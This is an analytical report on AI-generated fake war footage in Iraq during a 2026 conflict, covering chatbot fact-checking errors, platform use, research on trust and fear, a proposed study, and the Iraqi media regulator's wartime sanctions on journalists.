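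On the other side, the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the Iranian government's killing of protesters in January. The killings were real, but Alimardani and Rigot think he posted the picture to strengthen the case for war rather than to document them.

Motives are hard to separate. Within a few hours, @Aldhame711 both announced an Iranian victory and asked for followers. Whoever ran the account may have wanted to help Iran, build an audience or both. Often the only evidence of partisan motives is an account's earlier posts.

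### Asking Grok and Gemini

Many people who doubted a clip on X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, about it. Payne's *Video Does NOT Show Real Airstrike on U.S. Base in Qatar* (2026) reports that one user posted an AI video on 17 March as a "100% successful strike" on an American base in Qatar, and asked Grok in the same post whether it was real. Asking Grok was already common during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that users tagged Grok 353 times about a single AI video of a destroyed airport, and that it replied 312 times.

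ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content Verification* (2026) lists wrong answers Grok gave in the first month of the war. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* and the AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery* describe two more cases, one of which also involved Google's Gemini.

| What users asked about | What it was | Chatbot's answer |
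|---|---|---|
| Video of the Minab school after the strike | Genuine | Grok: a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan |
| Photograph of graves for the Minab victims | Genuine | Grok: Jakarta, Indonesia; Gemini: a disaster in Turkey |
| Video of missiles falling in an even pattern | AI-generated | Grok in English: Iranian strikes on Israel; Grok in Arabic: Gaza |
| Video of an Israeli strike in Gaza | Genuine but old | Grok: recent footage from Tehran |
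| Video of a fire in Glasgow | Genuine | Grok: Tel Aviv |

Grok labelled AI videos as real and a genuine photograph from the Glasgow fire as AI-generated. In the Minab case, it repeated its mistake for hours and called media reports a hoax, according to EBU. Someone who asked Grok about a video of a real strike nearby could therefore have been falsely reassured that it was fake.

Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what a picture shows, partly from the words of the question, rather than examining it as a human investigator would. The same video can therefore get different answers in English and Arabic, and a question that names Tel Aviv may make the model more likely to answer Tel Aviv. Mahadevan advised people to ask only about what is visible, such as the text on a sign or the objects in the frame, and to avoid asking "Is this real?"

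Gemini can also read Google's watermark, but it was wrong about where the photograph of the Minab graves came from, which no watermark test could determine. Researchers traced the photograph using satellite images of the cemetery.

These examples show that a chatbot's answer alone should not settle whether a strike happened. They do not give an error rate, because fact-checkers collect chatbots' mistakes and have little reason to publish correct answers. No published test covers Iraqi clips in Arabic or Kurdish.

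### What Iraqis use

Most of the evidence about payments, notes and Grok comes from X, which few Iraqis use. Ipsos' *Spotlight*Iraq* (2025), a technology survey, found that 4% of the users it asked were on X. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) gives audience figures from the platforms' advertising tools, and Rudaw reports account totals from the Digital Media Center, an Iraqi non-profit.

| Platform | Share of users, Ipsos | Accounts or advertising audience |
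|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 74% | no figure |
| Facebook | 60% | 20.8 million |
| Instagram | 46% | 21.5 million |
| TikTok | 39% | 40.1 million |
| YouTube | 30% | 24.7 million |
| Snapchat | 19% | 19.3 million |
| X | 4% | 2.74 million |

The two kinds of figure differ most for TikTok. Its advertising audience equals 147.6% of Iraq's adult population, so it cannot be a count of individual adults. The Digital Media Center blames duplicate and fake accounts, and children who give a false age may account for some of the excess. The centre's totals match DataReportal's for every platform that both cover, so they probably come from the same advertising tools and do not confirm each other. The Ipsos survey is a better guide to which platforms people use.

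None of these figures ranks platforms by news use, and Ipsos found that most people used social media mainly to keep up with family. *Social Media and the Virtual Public Sphere* (Al-Jasim and Al-Zarn, 2026), a study of how Iraqis discuss corruption, identified Facebook as the most widely used platform. *Social Media Use, Trust, and Surveillance in the Arab Region* (Omar, Beshara and Chibani) reports growing reliance on social media for news, but across the Arab world as a whole. Facebook and WhatsApp are therefore the most likely places for an Iraqi to have seen a false strike video, although a survey taken during the war might have produced different results. Ipsos' list also omits Telegram, where at least one of the Iraqi armed groups published its drone footage.

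X's payment rule could help people on Facebook and WhatsApp only indirectly, by discouraging people from making clips that later spread there. Meta, which owns both, has been moving towards crowd-written notes on Facebook and Instagram while cutting its investment in fact-checking, according to Brookings. WhatsApp messages are private, so a clip can pass through hundreds of family groups without any fact-checker seeing it. The psychologist Karim Al-Jabri told Shafaq News that many Iraqis repost videos without checking them. A video may also seem more trustworthy when a relative sends it.

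### The unidentified makers of the Iraqi clips

No Iraqi or foreign fact-checker has named the person who made an AI clip of a strike in Iraq. The depot picture from Erbil has been traced only to an Australian Facebook account, and Shafaq News named no accounts. The traced clips from elsewhere came from an entertainer on Instagram, a user of a Chinese video app and a man in Pakistan, which suggests that the makers of the Iraq clips need not be Iraqi. Someone outside Iraq could have typed a prompt such as "missile strike on Mosul at night" as easily as someone there.

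Warnings from inside Iraq have been equally general. On 5 April, the Sulaymaniyah branch of the Kurdistan Journalists Syndicate said that AI-generated pictures and videos of the war were circulating widely and told journalists not to share anything doubtful, according to Shafaq News' *Kurdistan journalists* (2026). The statement was about the Iran war as a whole.

The American and Saudi strikes of 29 July gave people a new reason to fabricate footage of Iraq, but no published check identifies an AI fake of those strikes. The nearest evidence is a report by the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria, on a Saturday that summer, probably 8 August, that the Interior Ministry said it had detected AI-fabricated rumours and republished old clips. If that date is right, the ministry's announcement came ten days after the strikes and some of the rumours may have been about them, but Alsumaria's summary mentions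 neither the strikes nor any particular clip.

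## What is known of the effect on Iraqis' sense of security

Researchers know even less about how these clips affected Iraqis than about who made them. The main testimony is in the Shafaq News report of 23 March, which quotes two residents and four specialists.

### What the residents and specialists said

Sana Abdulrahman, 24, said she no longer trusted social media, and that even the news media sometimes seemed to serve "different agendas". Hassan Ali had repeatedly believed videos that he later discovered were fake. He said people see hundreds of clips a day and tend to believe them without question.

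Both describe not knowing what to believe, but neither mentions fear or says that a false clip made them feel less safe, cancel a journey or keep a child at home.

The claims about fear come from the psychologist Karim Al-Jabri. He said that people can question an ordinary rumour, but a picture seems tangible and has a stronger emotional effect. He thinks repeated exposure causes confusion, anxiety and lasting uncertainty, and that the habit of sharing clips without checking them makes this worse. He expects people to become either numb or more afraid over time.

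Mohamad Awada, a specialist in educational technology, said that constant exposure to fabrications gradually weakens people's ability to recognise them. He was most concerned about young people who get their news from social media, where algorithms keep showing them similar material. The technology analyst Othman Akram worried that people who discover some fakes may begin to doubt verified reports too. Ihab Adnan Sinjari, another technology expert, said that AI content could confuse the public and complicate decisions during a crisis.

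These are reasonable hypotheses, but Shafaq News cites no survey, clinical records or other counts to support them. Two interviews can show that a reaction exists, but not how common it is. Al-Jabri's prediction is also hard to test as stated, because either more or less fear would fit it.

The testimony combines four possible effects:

- People believe in attacks that did not happen.
- People misjudge the size of attacks that did happen.
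- People doubt genuine footage.
- People become anxious, or see so many alarming clips that they stop reacting.

Researchers would have to measure belief in fabricated attacks separately from general distrust of video, since the two can offset each other. Someone who distrusts every video is unlikely to believe in an invented attack, but may also ignore a real one.

### Believing in attacks that did not happen

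*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in February and March 2025. About half of them saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. They answered 28% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Only about 2% got all three right.

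The quiz was meant to teach readers how hard the task is, so the researchers presumably chose difficult pictures. A typical AI clip of a strike may be easier to recognise, particularly for someone who knows the city.

Failing to recognise an AI picture is also different from believing a claim about the world. NewsGuard's *Reality Gap Index* describes a regular survey in which the polling company YouGov asks 1,000 American adults whether three widespread false claims are "True", "False" or "Not Sure". According to beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*, 35% of respondents believed that a set of AI-generated pictures and videos of Donald Trump from August 2025 was authentic, and another 38% were unsure.

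That survey contains only false claims, so it cannot show how many of the 35% would have accepted a true claim just as readily. Its claims had also already spread widely, so they are probably more convincing than most falsehoods.

Neither the German readers nor the American respondents were living under air attack. The best evidence on how living under attack changes belief comes from an earlier war in Iraq. *Proximity to the Fighting and the Puncturing of Factual Bias in Iraq* (Silverman, 2024) combined a nationwide survey of Iraqis with Airwars' records of where the US-led coalition bombed the Islamic State. Many respondents held false beliefs about the campaign, for example that the coalition was targeting Shia-led militias. But those who lived closer to the strikes or had lived under Islamic State rule were much less likely to hold them.

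*When Misinformation Means the Difference Between Life and Death*, Colley's (2026) review of Silverman's book, gives the two proposed reasons: people near the fighting can often see what is happening, and they have a strong motive to get it right because their safety may depend on it. The book reports a similar pattern in Pakistan, where people in regions struck by American drones had more accurate beliefs about the strikes than people elsewhere.

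This evidence is correlational, and the areas that the Islamic State held differed politically from the rest of the country. Silverman found that political leanings also shaped what people believed, so some of the apparent effect of distance could come from politics. The false beliefs were about whom the coalition was bombing and why, and the survey did not test reactions to fabricated video.

Still, the finding suggests that people far from Erbil were more likely to believe a fake such as the picture of a burning ammunition depot there. Had the depot really been burning, residents would probably have heard munitions exploding, but their relatives in Basra could not check that way. Because there were attacks in many provinces, someone could witness one strike and depend entirely on a phone for news of the next. Colley adds that refugees who leave a war zone may become as easy to mislead as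 anyone else, because they no longer see events for themselves.

### Misjudging the size of real attacks

No known experiment has measured how much an AI-enhanced war picture changes people's estimate of the damage. The usual quiz, in which people sort pictures into real and fake, is badly suited to measuring this, because someone who answered "real" for the exaggerated picture of the fire near Erbil airport would be right that there was a fire but wrong about its size.

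In a better test, researchers would show the original photograph to one group and the enhanced version to another, then ask both groups how large the fire was and whether they would drive past the airport that day. The difference between the groups' answers would measure the effect of the enhancement, even if everyone believed the fire was real.

Labelling such a picture as AI could cause the opposite mistake. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels on images, describes an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels lowered people's trust even in true news headlines, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. If people interpret picture labels the same way, a label on the airport picture could make them dismiss the fire along with the added flames. But that experiment tested text, and people may be more used to photographs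 being edited.

Some people may not care that a picture is inaccurate if they know that the event was real. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who accepted that AI had probably edited the picture of the blood-spattered schoolbag from Minab, but added that "the meaning is real". If someone thinks this way about a picture that exaggerates a fire, they have little reason to revise their idea of the fire's size when a fact-checker finds an AI watermark.

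### Doubting genuine footage

People who know that fakes are common can also mistake genuine footage for fake. Chopra describes a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu in which a trick of the light made part of his palm look like a sixth finger. An X post that used the finger to suggest he was dead got nearly five million views. Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands. One AI detector rated that video 96.9% AI-generated, though other detectors disagreed. The speculation continued even after a third video, with the American ambassador.

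Manara Magazine (2026) reports that many people also dismissed genuine video of Iranian missiles striking Tel Aviv as AI-generated. Some Iranian opposition accounts abroad made the same false claim about the photograph of the Minab graves, according to Alimardani and Rigot. In Iraq, the clearest known example is a single reader's comment that dismissed the 14 March drone video from Victory Base as AI.

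Such doubt can create a liar's dividend, which is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to be common. President Trump wrote during the war that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning and that AI had generated the pictures. Some pictures of burning ships were AI fakes, but Iranian attacks had damaged American bases, and he made no exception for genuine pictures of them.

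Two sets of experiments have tested whether calling a genuine video fake works, and their results seem to conflict.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals from text or video, then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim raised support for the politician when the evidence was text, but was largely ineffective among the 3,467 participants who saw video.

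Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Everyone watched a genuine video of an American politician slurring a speech. Some then read a false statement that the video was a deepfake, a realistic AI fabrication, while others read an apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the video was technically manipulated, the false claim raised the average rating from 4.09 to 5.21 for one politician and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. It also raised ratings of both politicians' leadership by more than a point.

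Every group in the German experiment read a response. An apology confirms that the video is genuine, so the gap between the groups could come partly from the apology hurting the politician. Only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings came through the belief that the video was fake, which supports this reading. The American experiments were a stricter test because they compared calling a video fake with staying silent.

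That comparison is also closer to wartime conditions, since armies rarely apologise for a strike within hours and often say nothing. But Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe things they have seen before, whereas a video of the previous night's strike would have been new to everyone in Iraq. Together, the two studies suggest a denial can make some people doubt a genuine video, but they do not show how many Iraqis would accept a denial from a government or militia they already support or oppose.

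Neither study found that a false claim of fakery directly lowered trust in the media, but other experiments have found that learning about AI can. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), an article in the International Journal of Communication, tested lessons about generative AI in an online experiment and found that information about generative AI makes news less believable.

The quiz at Süddeutsche Zeitung had a similar but small effect. Readers who tried to identify AI pictures became more worried about misinformation than readers who took a quiz about current affairs. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations, or about 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Trust in news outlets and platforms fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, although Campante and colleagues reported a fall of 0.1 in an earlier abstract.

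The readers who had taken the AI quiz also visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and after five months they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues attribute this to readers thinking the newspaper had become more useful than the alternatives, even though they trusted it slightly less.

That explanation requires an outlet that people already trust. In the comparison group, readers rated their trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung at 2.91 out of 3 and in TikTok at 0.26. An Iraqi such as Abdulrahman, who suspects the media of serving different agendas, may have no outlet he trusts that much.

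In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with 1,683 other people, and this time the quiz did not increase concern, though the sample was large enough to detect an effect of the original size. One possible reason is that people already knew by then how convincing AI pictures had become. If Iraqis knew this too, seeing another fake in March may have added little to their doubts.

### Whether disbelief does more harm than belief

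Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, told AFP that the main problem is that people "see real news and they don't trust it anymore", rather than that they believe disinformation. Chopra quotes two other experts, who give nearly opposite advice. Thomas Nowotny, who leads an AI research group at the University of Sussex, wants people to treat photos, video and audio like hearsay. Hannah Covington of the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, warns that people who stop trusting everything are doing what bad actors want.

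Whether suspicion helps depends partly on how well people can tell real clips from fakes. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates that ability from general suspicion. If $H$ is the share of genuine clips that someone accepts and $F$ is the share of fakes that they accept, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling genuine clips from fakes, and a higher $c$ means they are more suspicious of all clips, genuine or fake.

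Suppose a viewer in Baghdad accepts 80% of genuine clips and 40% of fakes. After a month of reading about AI, the viewer accepts 60% and 20%. The viewer is now more suspicious of all clips and believes half as many fakes, but is no better at telling fakes from genuine clips, since $d'$ is about 1.1 in both cases.

Whether greater scepticism reduces a viewer's mistakes depends on how much of the footage they see is fake. In an invented example where 80 of 100 clips are genuine, a more sceptical viewer believes four fakes instead of eight but rejects 32 genuine clips instead of 16, so total mistakes rise from 24 to 36. If 80 of the 100 clips are fake, total mistakes fall from 36 to 24. Nobody knows the real proportion in Iraqis' feeds. De Saint Laurent's concern is strongest where most footage is genuine, as it may well be in a country under daily attack.

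Mistaking a genuine warning for a fake can be fatal, while believing a false one may lead to no more than a lost night's sleep. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the June 2025 war, some Iranians assumed their government was inventing or exaggerating the deaths from Israeli and American strikes, until they saw the results themselves. People also doubted Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague or inaccurate, while AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside official messages.

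But believing fake footage can be dangerous too. A fake video of a strike on a residential street could send people onto roads that are actually under attack, or persuade them to take revenge on a group they blame. Disbelief can also have sudden political effects. In Gabon, according to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup.

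De Saint Laurent's view is therefore plausible for Iraq, especially for warnings and reports of nearby attacks, but the evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. The five million people who viewed one post did not necessarily believe it, and in the experiments the effects on general trust were small or absent. The experiments also tested reactions to a single quiz or statement, not to weeks of false clips, and no study has compared the two kinds of harm in a population under attack.

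### Fear and numbness

Studies of wartime media use give the best idea of how fabricated clips might affect fear, but they measure exposure to news in general and do not separate false footage from true.

Dann and Gueron-Sela (2026), in *Media News Engagement and Parent–Child Well-being during Regional Conflict*, asked 193 Israeli parents of small children to fill in a questionnaire every evening for a week in early 2024. The parents rated six emotions, including fear, stress and worry, and recorded how much news they had followed and whether they or their child had experienced a war-related event. Comparing each parent's answers across days reduces the influence of lasting differences between parents, such as how anxious they generally are.

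Parents felt worse on days when they followed more news than usual. Each step up in the time they spent on one type of media was associated with a rise of 0.42 points on a distress scale from 6 to 30. Direct experience of the war that day, such as a rocket alarm, was associated with a rise of 3.7 points, about as much as nine steps of extra media use. Real danger therefore had a much stronger association with distress than a modest increase in news, but several extra hours of news could be associated with a larger rise.

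Parents reported their feelings and their media use at the same time, so it is unclear whether media use affected their feelings or frightened people looked for more news. The participants were all Jewish Israelis, who had sirens and shelters that many Iraqis lacked, so the size of the effect may be different among Iraqis.

Two other surveys found similar associations:

- Zwilling, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Digital Media Engagement During Wartime*, surveyed 512 Israeli adults in January 2024. The people whose use of digital media had grown most since the war began had a median stress score of 2.39, compared with 2.01 for the rest. Stress also went with greater use of official and institutional services, which suggests that anxious people were looking for information as well as reacting to it.
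- *Exposure to Conflict-Related News and Psychological Distress Among Nursing Students* covers students in Saudi Arabia during the escalation that began in February 2026. Nearly 60% reported moderate to severe anxiety. Concern about safety explained much of the association between exposure to the conflict and distress.

The Saudi survey is the closest to Iraq in time and subject, but the nursing students it surveyed are under pressure for other reasons, and Iran's attacks on the Gulf gave them good reason to worry about safety. Earlier research on false information specifically is mixed. *Perceived Disinformation, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in the Czech Population* cites work that found no strong link between anxiety and belief in disinformation in most of the countries it examined, although depression was associated with such beliefs.

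Seeing war news unintentionally may be more stressful than seeking it out. Dann and Gueron-Sela cite a study from the Russia-Ukraine war in which people who saw war news without looking for it had more severe stress symptoms than those who searched for it. An unsolicited clip in a family WhatsApp group, whether real or AI-generated, would be this kind of exposure.

There is less evidence for numbness. In the Israeli diaries, children who had experienced few war-related events were more distressed on days when they were exposed to more news, but children who had experienced many were not. The second group may have stopped reacting. However, when the researchers compared families, children's average news exposure was most strongly associated with distress in the families with the most direct experience of war. These results do not support a simple claim that people get used to alarming footage,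 and they rely on parents' reports of their children's distress.

### Iraqi surveys from before the war

Iraqis felt unusually safe in the year before the war. Gallup's *Iraq Faces New Test 23 Years After Invasion* (2026) reports that 81% of adults in 2025 felt safe walking alone at night where they lived, up from 34% in 2009 and slightly above the regional average of 78%. Only 5% named safety and security as the country's most important problem. Confidence in the army and in the local police had each reached 82%, and confidence in the national government was above 50%.

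These figures are an imperfect baseline. A question about walking at night mostly measures fear of crime and street violence, and someone could feel safe from robbery but not from a missile. Gallup's list of institutions does not include the media, so its figures cannot show whether Abdulrahman's distrust was common before the war.

No comparable measurement exists from during or after the fighting. Arab Barometer's interviews in Iraq ended on 2 November 2025, according to its *Gaza War and Regional Escalation Reshape Public Opinion Across MENA*. Its first results published after the war, in *Changing Views of Iran After the 2026 War*, come from Mauritania. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, commissioned a survey of 8,475 people in seven societies between May and July 2026, but the survey did not include Iraq.

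Even if a new survey found that Iraqis felt much less safe, it could not by itself show that AI footage was responsible, because the country had also been bombed for weeks.

### Other reasons for fear and distrust

The real attacks are the simplest explanation for fear, since drones, missiles and debris were falling near homes. The Israeli diaries also suggest that direct experience affects people more than an ordinary increase in news. AI footage may have added to the fear, particularly in provinces with few attacks, but the Iraqi testimony does not show how much.

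Distrust is harder to explain. Abdulrahman's complaint about "different agendas" refers to partisan media, and Iraqis disagreed about the countries at war long before they saw these clips. Gallup found that 52% of Shia Iraqis approved of Iran's leadership in 2025, compared with 23% of Sunnis. Viewers on either side had political reasons to reject a video that showed their side losing.

Official silence may have produced both the distrust and the fakes. In *The first AI war*, published by the European disinformation research network EDMO, fact-checkers at the Iranian group Factnameh say they expected the usual flood of old videos with new captions when explosions hit Tehran on 13 June 2025. At first they found none, because residents were posting plenty of genuine footage. In Iraq, by contrast, the authorities published no full list of strikes, and those in Erbil restricted filming. A lack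 of reliable information could have made people both more suspicious of officials and more willing to share false clips, without either causing the other.

Alimardani and Rigot also blame decades of official lying for much of the disbelief in Iran, and think AI makes the disbelief worse. Their argument may apply less to Iraq, where most people had confidence in the army and police before the war. That confidence could have made an official denial of a fake more effective, but official silence more disappointing.

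AI fabrications were also only part of the false material. AFP had published more than 500 fact-checks about the war by 1 April, according to Chopra, and between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. Fact-checkers do not sample at random, so the true share may differ. But someone who says fake videos destroyed their trust may be thinking of old footage and video game clips as much as AI.

### A study that could separate the causes

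A study could combine Silverman's strike records with the daily questionnaires that the Israeli parents filled in, and add an experiment:

1. Researchers recruit several thousand adults by phone, in provinces with many attacks and provinces with few. They record each person's usual news sources, political leanings and sense of safety.
2. Every evening for two weeks, participants report what they heard or felt nearby, which clips they saw, how safe they felt and whether they changed any plans.
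3. Researchers compare these answers with independent records of each attack's place and time, and check the clips that participants describe.
4. They assign participants at random to four groups. One receives prompt, verified bulletins about real attacks, another receives warnings about current AI fakes, a third receives both, and a fourth receives neither until the study ends.
5. At the end, everyone judges a mixture of genuine clips, AI-generated footage and AI-enhanced images of past events. They say whether each event happened and how large it was, and the researchers then explain which clips were false.

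Giving people corrections is safer than showing new fakes to people who may be under attack. The four groups would also reveal whether warnings about AI make people better at judging clips or only more suspicious. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Real attacks | Fear rises after nearby strikes, whichever clips people saw |
| AI footage | Fear rises after false clips even where there were no strikes |
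| Partisan media | Distrust depends mainly on people's usual channels and politics |
| Official silence | Verified bulletins reduce fear and distrust |

Several causes could operate together, and the study could estimate how much each contributes. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 6,400 in each to detect a difference of 0.05. Surveying the same people daily would reduce those numbers somewhat.

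The researchers would also need to recruit people during a quiet period. If they waited for the next round of strikes, they would have no earlier answers from the same people, and fear of the bombs would already be mixed with fear of the videos.

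## How the authorities in Baghdad and the Kurdistan Region responded

The Iraqi authorities denied some false reports, but most of the measures they announced during the war restricted journalists and commentators. None of these measures is known to have dealt with a particular piece of AI-generated footage. The authorities could have countered both the fakes and the distrust by promptly publishing verified information about real attacks.

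### The regulator's powers

Paul Bremer, the US administrator of occupied Iraq, set up the country's media regulator, the Communications and Media Commission (CMC), in March 2004 with a decree called Order 65. *The Role of Order 65 in Establishing the Communication and Media Commission* (al-khalidy, 2022) says the CMC received exclusive authority to regulate telecommunications and broadcasting and to write its own rules. The order's preamble called for regulation that would "empower rather than restrain independent and impartial commentary".

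Bremer divided the work between several bodies, including a nine-member Board of Commissioners, a director-general, a hearings panel and an appeals board, according to the Washington Institute's *Profile* of the CMC. Iraq's 2005 constitution made the CMC financially and administratively independent. The constitution also guarantees freedom of expression as long as it does not violate "public order and morality", a condition that gives a regulator considerable discretion.

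The Communications and Media Commission (CMC) extended its regulation to online platforms in February 2025 with its *Framework Regulations for Digital Platforms and Services* (2025). Every social media company with users in Iraq, local or foreign, now needs a licence, while foreign AI companies only have to notify the CMC. Companies that let people post must, as far as is technically feasible, review the posts, remove illegal or harmful ones and hear appeals. The CMC can warn, fine or suspend companies that fail to do so. Companies had 12 months to comply, until 17 February 2026, eleven days before the war began.

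In theory, the CMC could have pressed Facebook or TikTok to take down a false strike video, but the regulations were poorly suited to this. The annex on prohibited content covers blasphemy, gambling, witchcraft, insults and sexual material, but not fabricated news or false war footage. The closest entry is "cyber fraud and forgery". The CMC promised to publish separate AI rules, and the size of its fines, "in due time". X's rule on paying for undisclosed AI war videos was narrow, but the company had written it for this problem. It is unclear whether Meta or TikTok had an Iraqi licence when the war began.

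### What the CMC said and what it did

In March, the CMC said it was tracking fabricated news and inflammatory messages and working with other authorities on legal action against violators. Shafaq News, which reported this, did not give the number of accounts or cite any cases. It noted a concern that officials would struggle to tell deliberate disinformation from ordinary users' posts.

The sanctions on record fell mostly on people who appear on television. The Press Freedom Advocacy Association in Iraq's *A Guillotine Violating the Constitution* lists CMC decisions by date from 1 December 2025 to 31 May 2026. Two wartime warnings are missing from the list, one in Shafaq News' *Iraq’s CMC warns UTV over broadcast violation* (2026) and one in Shafaq News' *Iraq bans media figures, orders Al-Arabiya report removal* (2026). With those added, the CMC took 17 measures between 28 February and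 the ceasefire of 8 April:

- nine bans on commentators and journalists, lasting from 20 days to a year
- five warnings, to the channels UTV, Al-Arabiya Al-Hadath and Al Jazeera English, the analyst Kamil al-Kinani and the journalist Ahmed Abdul Sada
- a 20-day suspension of the political programme *Truth Be Told*
- a fine of 40 million dinars for the channel Al-Ayyam
- a reprimand for a presenter who had not stopped her guests from arguing.

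The year-long ban applied to the political analyst Ghaith al-Tamimi, whom the CMC accused of inaccuracy and of inciting violence and hatred. The UTV warning concerned opinions expressed by the programme's presenter, Ahmed Mulla Talal, who had criticised the government's position and called Iraq one of the main losers of the war. The CMC objected that this could "raise public concern" and gave him and the channel ten days to adjust the programme.

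Only one of the 17 measures is known to have been about a social media post. On 24 March, the head of the CMC's executive body banned the analyst Najah Mohammed Ali from the media for 45 days over something he posted. The association does not describe the post, so it could have contained an AI picture, but nothing in the record suggests it did.

The CMC was already punishing commentators before the war. The association's list has 10 measures in the 89 days before 28 February, 15 in the 40 days of fighting and five in the 53 days after. Sanctions were more than three times as frequent during the war, but their character did not change. In January, for example, the CMC banned the activist Ahmed al-Washah for 90 days for breaching "public decency". According to Shafaq News' *Iraq imposes media bans, fines tv channels over broadcast violations*, the official document noted that he had described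 the government as one of factions loyal to Iran.

### A convoy and a clinic

On Sunday 29 March, the CMC warned two foreign channels, Al Arabiya and Al Jazeera English, over their war reporting. 964media's *Iraq warns Al Arabiya, Al Jazeera English over coverage of strikes* gives the fullest account of both cases.

On 28 March, the Saudi-owned channel Al-Arabiya Al-Hadath showed pickup trucks with Iranian and Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF) flags and described them as PMF forces moving from Basra towards Iran. Iraqi officials said the trucks were carrying humanitarian aid. Iraq's Communications and Media Commission (CMC) ordered the channel to remove the report and apologise, and the channel took it down.

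This case comes closest to the problem of false footage, since the video was genuine but its description was disputed. The CMC also had a good safety argument. American and Israeli aircraft were bombing the PMF, and a pilot or planner who believed the report could have mistaken an aid convoy for a military one. But the published accounts offer no evidence for the official version beyond the officials' own statements.

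The other warning concerned an Al Jazeera English report of 26 March on the Habbaniyah base in Anbar. The attack was real and killed seven soldiers on 25 March. The Defence Ministry said that an airstrike had hit a military clinic and an engineering unit and injured 13 people (Shafaq News, *Iraqi Defense Ministry*, 2026). In *Iraqis mourn fighters killed in attacks*, Karim and Harki (2026) describe meeting a medic in front of the rubble who said that only he and two colleagues were left of the unit.

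Al Jazeera's coverage on the day of the strike made two claims that went beyond the ministry's statement:

- The United States had carried out the strike. Al Jazeera English's summary of its broadcast, which Libnanews (2026) copied, said so outright.
- The PMF was the intended target. The same summary said this, and an Iraqi police source told Al Jazeera that the strike was aimed at PMF positions, according to an article republished as Bangladesh Post's *‘A heinous crime’: Air strikes kill seven fighters in Iraq’s Anbar* (2026).

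The report of 26 March probably repeated these claims. This is an inference, because Shafaq News, 964media, the press freedom association and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) all describe the CMC's warning about the report, but none quotes the report itself.

The CMC complained of "misleading information to public opinion and an offense to Iraqi state institutions", in 964media's translation, but did not identify a false statement. It may have objected to the United States being blamed. Iraqi officials had not directly accused Washington, and L'Orient Today's *US says claims it targeted Iraqi security forces categorically false* (2026) reports that on 26 March a State Department spokesperson called any claim that the United States had targeted Iraqi security forces "categorically false". But Baghdad had just decided to summon the American chargé d'affaires over the previous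 day's strike on the same base, so it is hard to see how blaming the Americans offended the state.

The claim about the PMF fits the complaint better because it implied that an army clinic stood beside a militia target, whereas the ministry described the dead as servicemen working in a medical facility. Al Jazeera was not the only outlet to report this claim. Shafaq News' *Habbaniyah base attack kills military medical officer, Al-Anbar* (2026) cites a security source who said warplanes had struck the PMF's "medical and intelligence headquarters" inside the joint base. Both versions can be true if the army and the PMF were sharing the site.

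The CMC told Al-Jazeera English to either remove the report or broadcast a clarification "in line with approved data and the official position of the Iraqi state". It also threatened to suspend the channel for repeated breaches, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq warns Al-Jazeera English over misinformation* (2026). Agreement with the government is a poor test of accuracy when a ministry and a security source disagree about what the bombs hit.

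### Whether the CMC exceeded its powers

At the end of May, the press freedom association argued that most of these decisions were unlawful. Shafaq News' *Press freedom group criticizes Iraq’s CMC over 28 media sanctions* (2026) counted five programme suspensions, three fines, two warnings to Arab broadcasters and 18 bans on individuals. The association's figure is 30 because it also counts one individual warning and one reprimand. A table in its report gives a total of 70, which must be a mistake, since the entries add up to 30.

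The association makes three legal arguments:

1. Only the Board of Commissioners can impose penalties under Section 8 of Order 65. The association says that the executive director, Baligh Abu Kallal, issued a significant number of the decisions without referring them to the board.
2. Order 65 does not list a ban on appearing in the media among the permitted penalties.
3. The CMC punished people for posts on social media, although its own broadcasting rules do not cover such posts and it had announced in March 2023 that it was freezing stricter rules for social media.

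The second argument matters most, because it would invalidate all 18 bans regardless of what the commentators had said or who signed the decisions. The first is harder to assess, since the association does not specify which decisions bypassed the board. The third concerns at least three people. Besides Ali, the CMC banned Abdul Sada and the analyst Imad al-Musafir for 60 days on 27 April over false material that it said they had published on a Meta platform.

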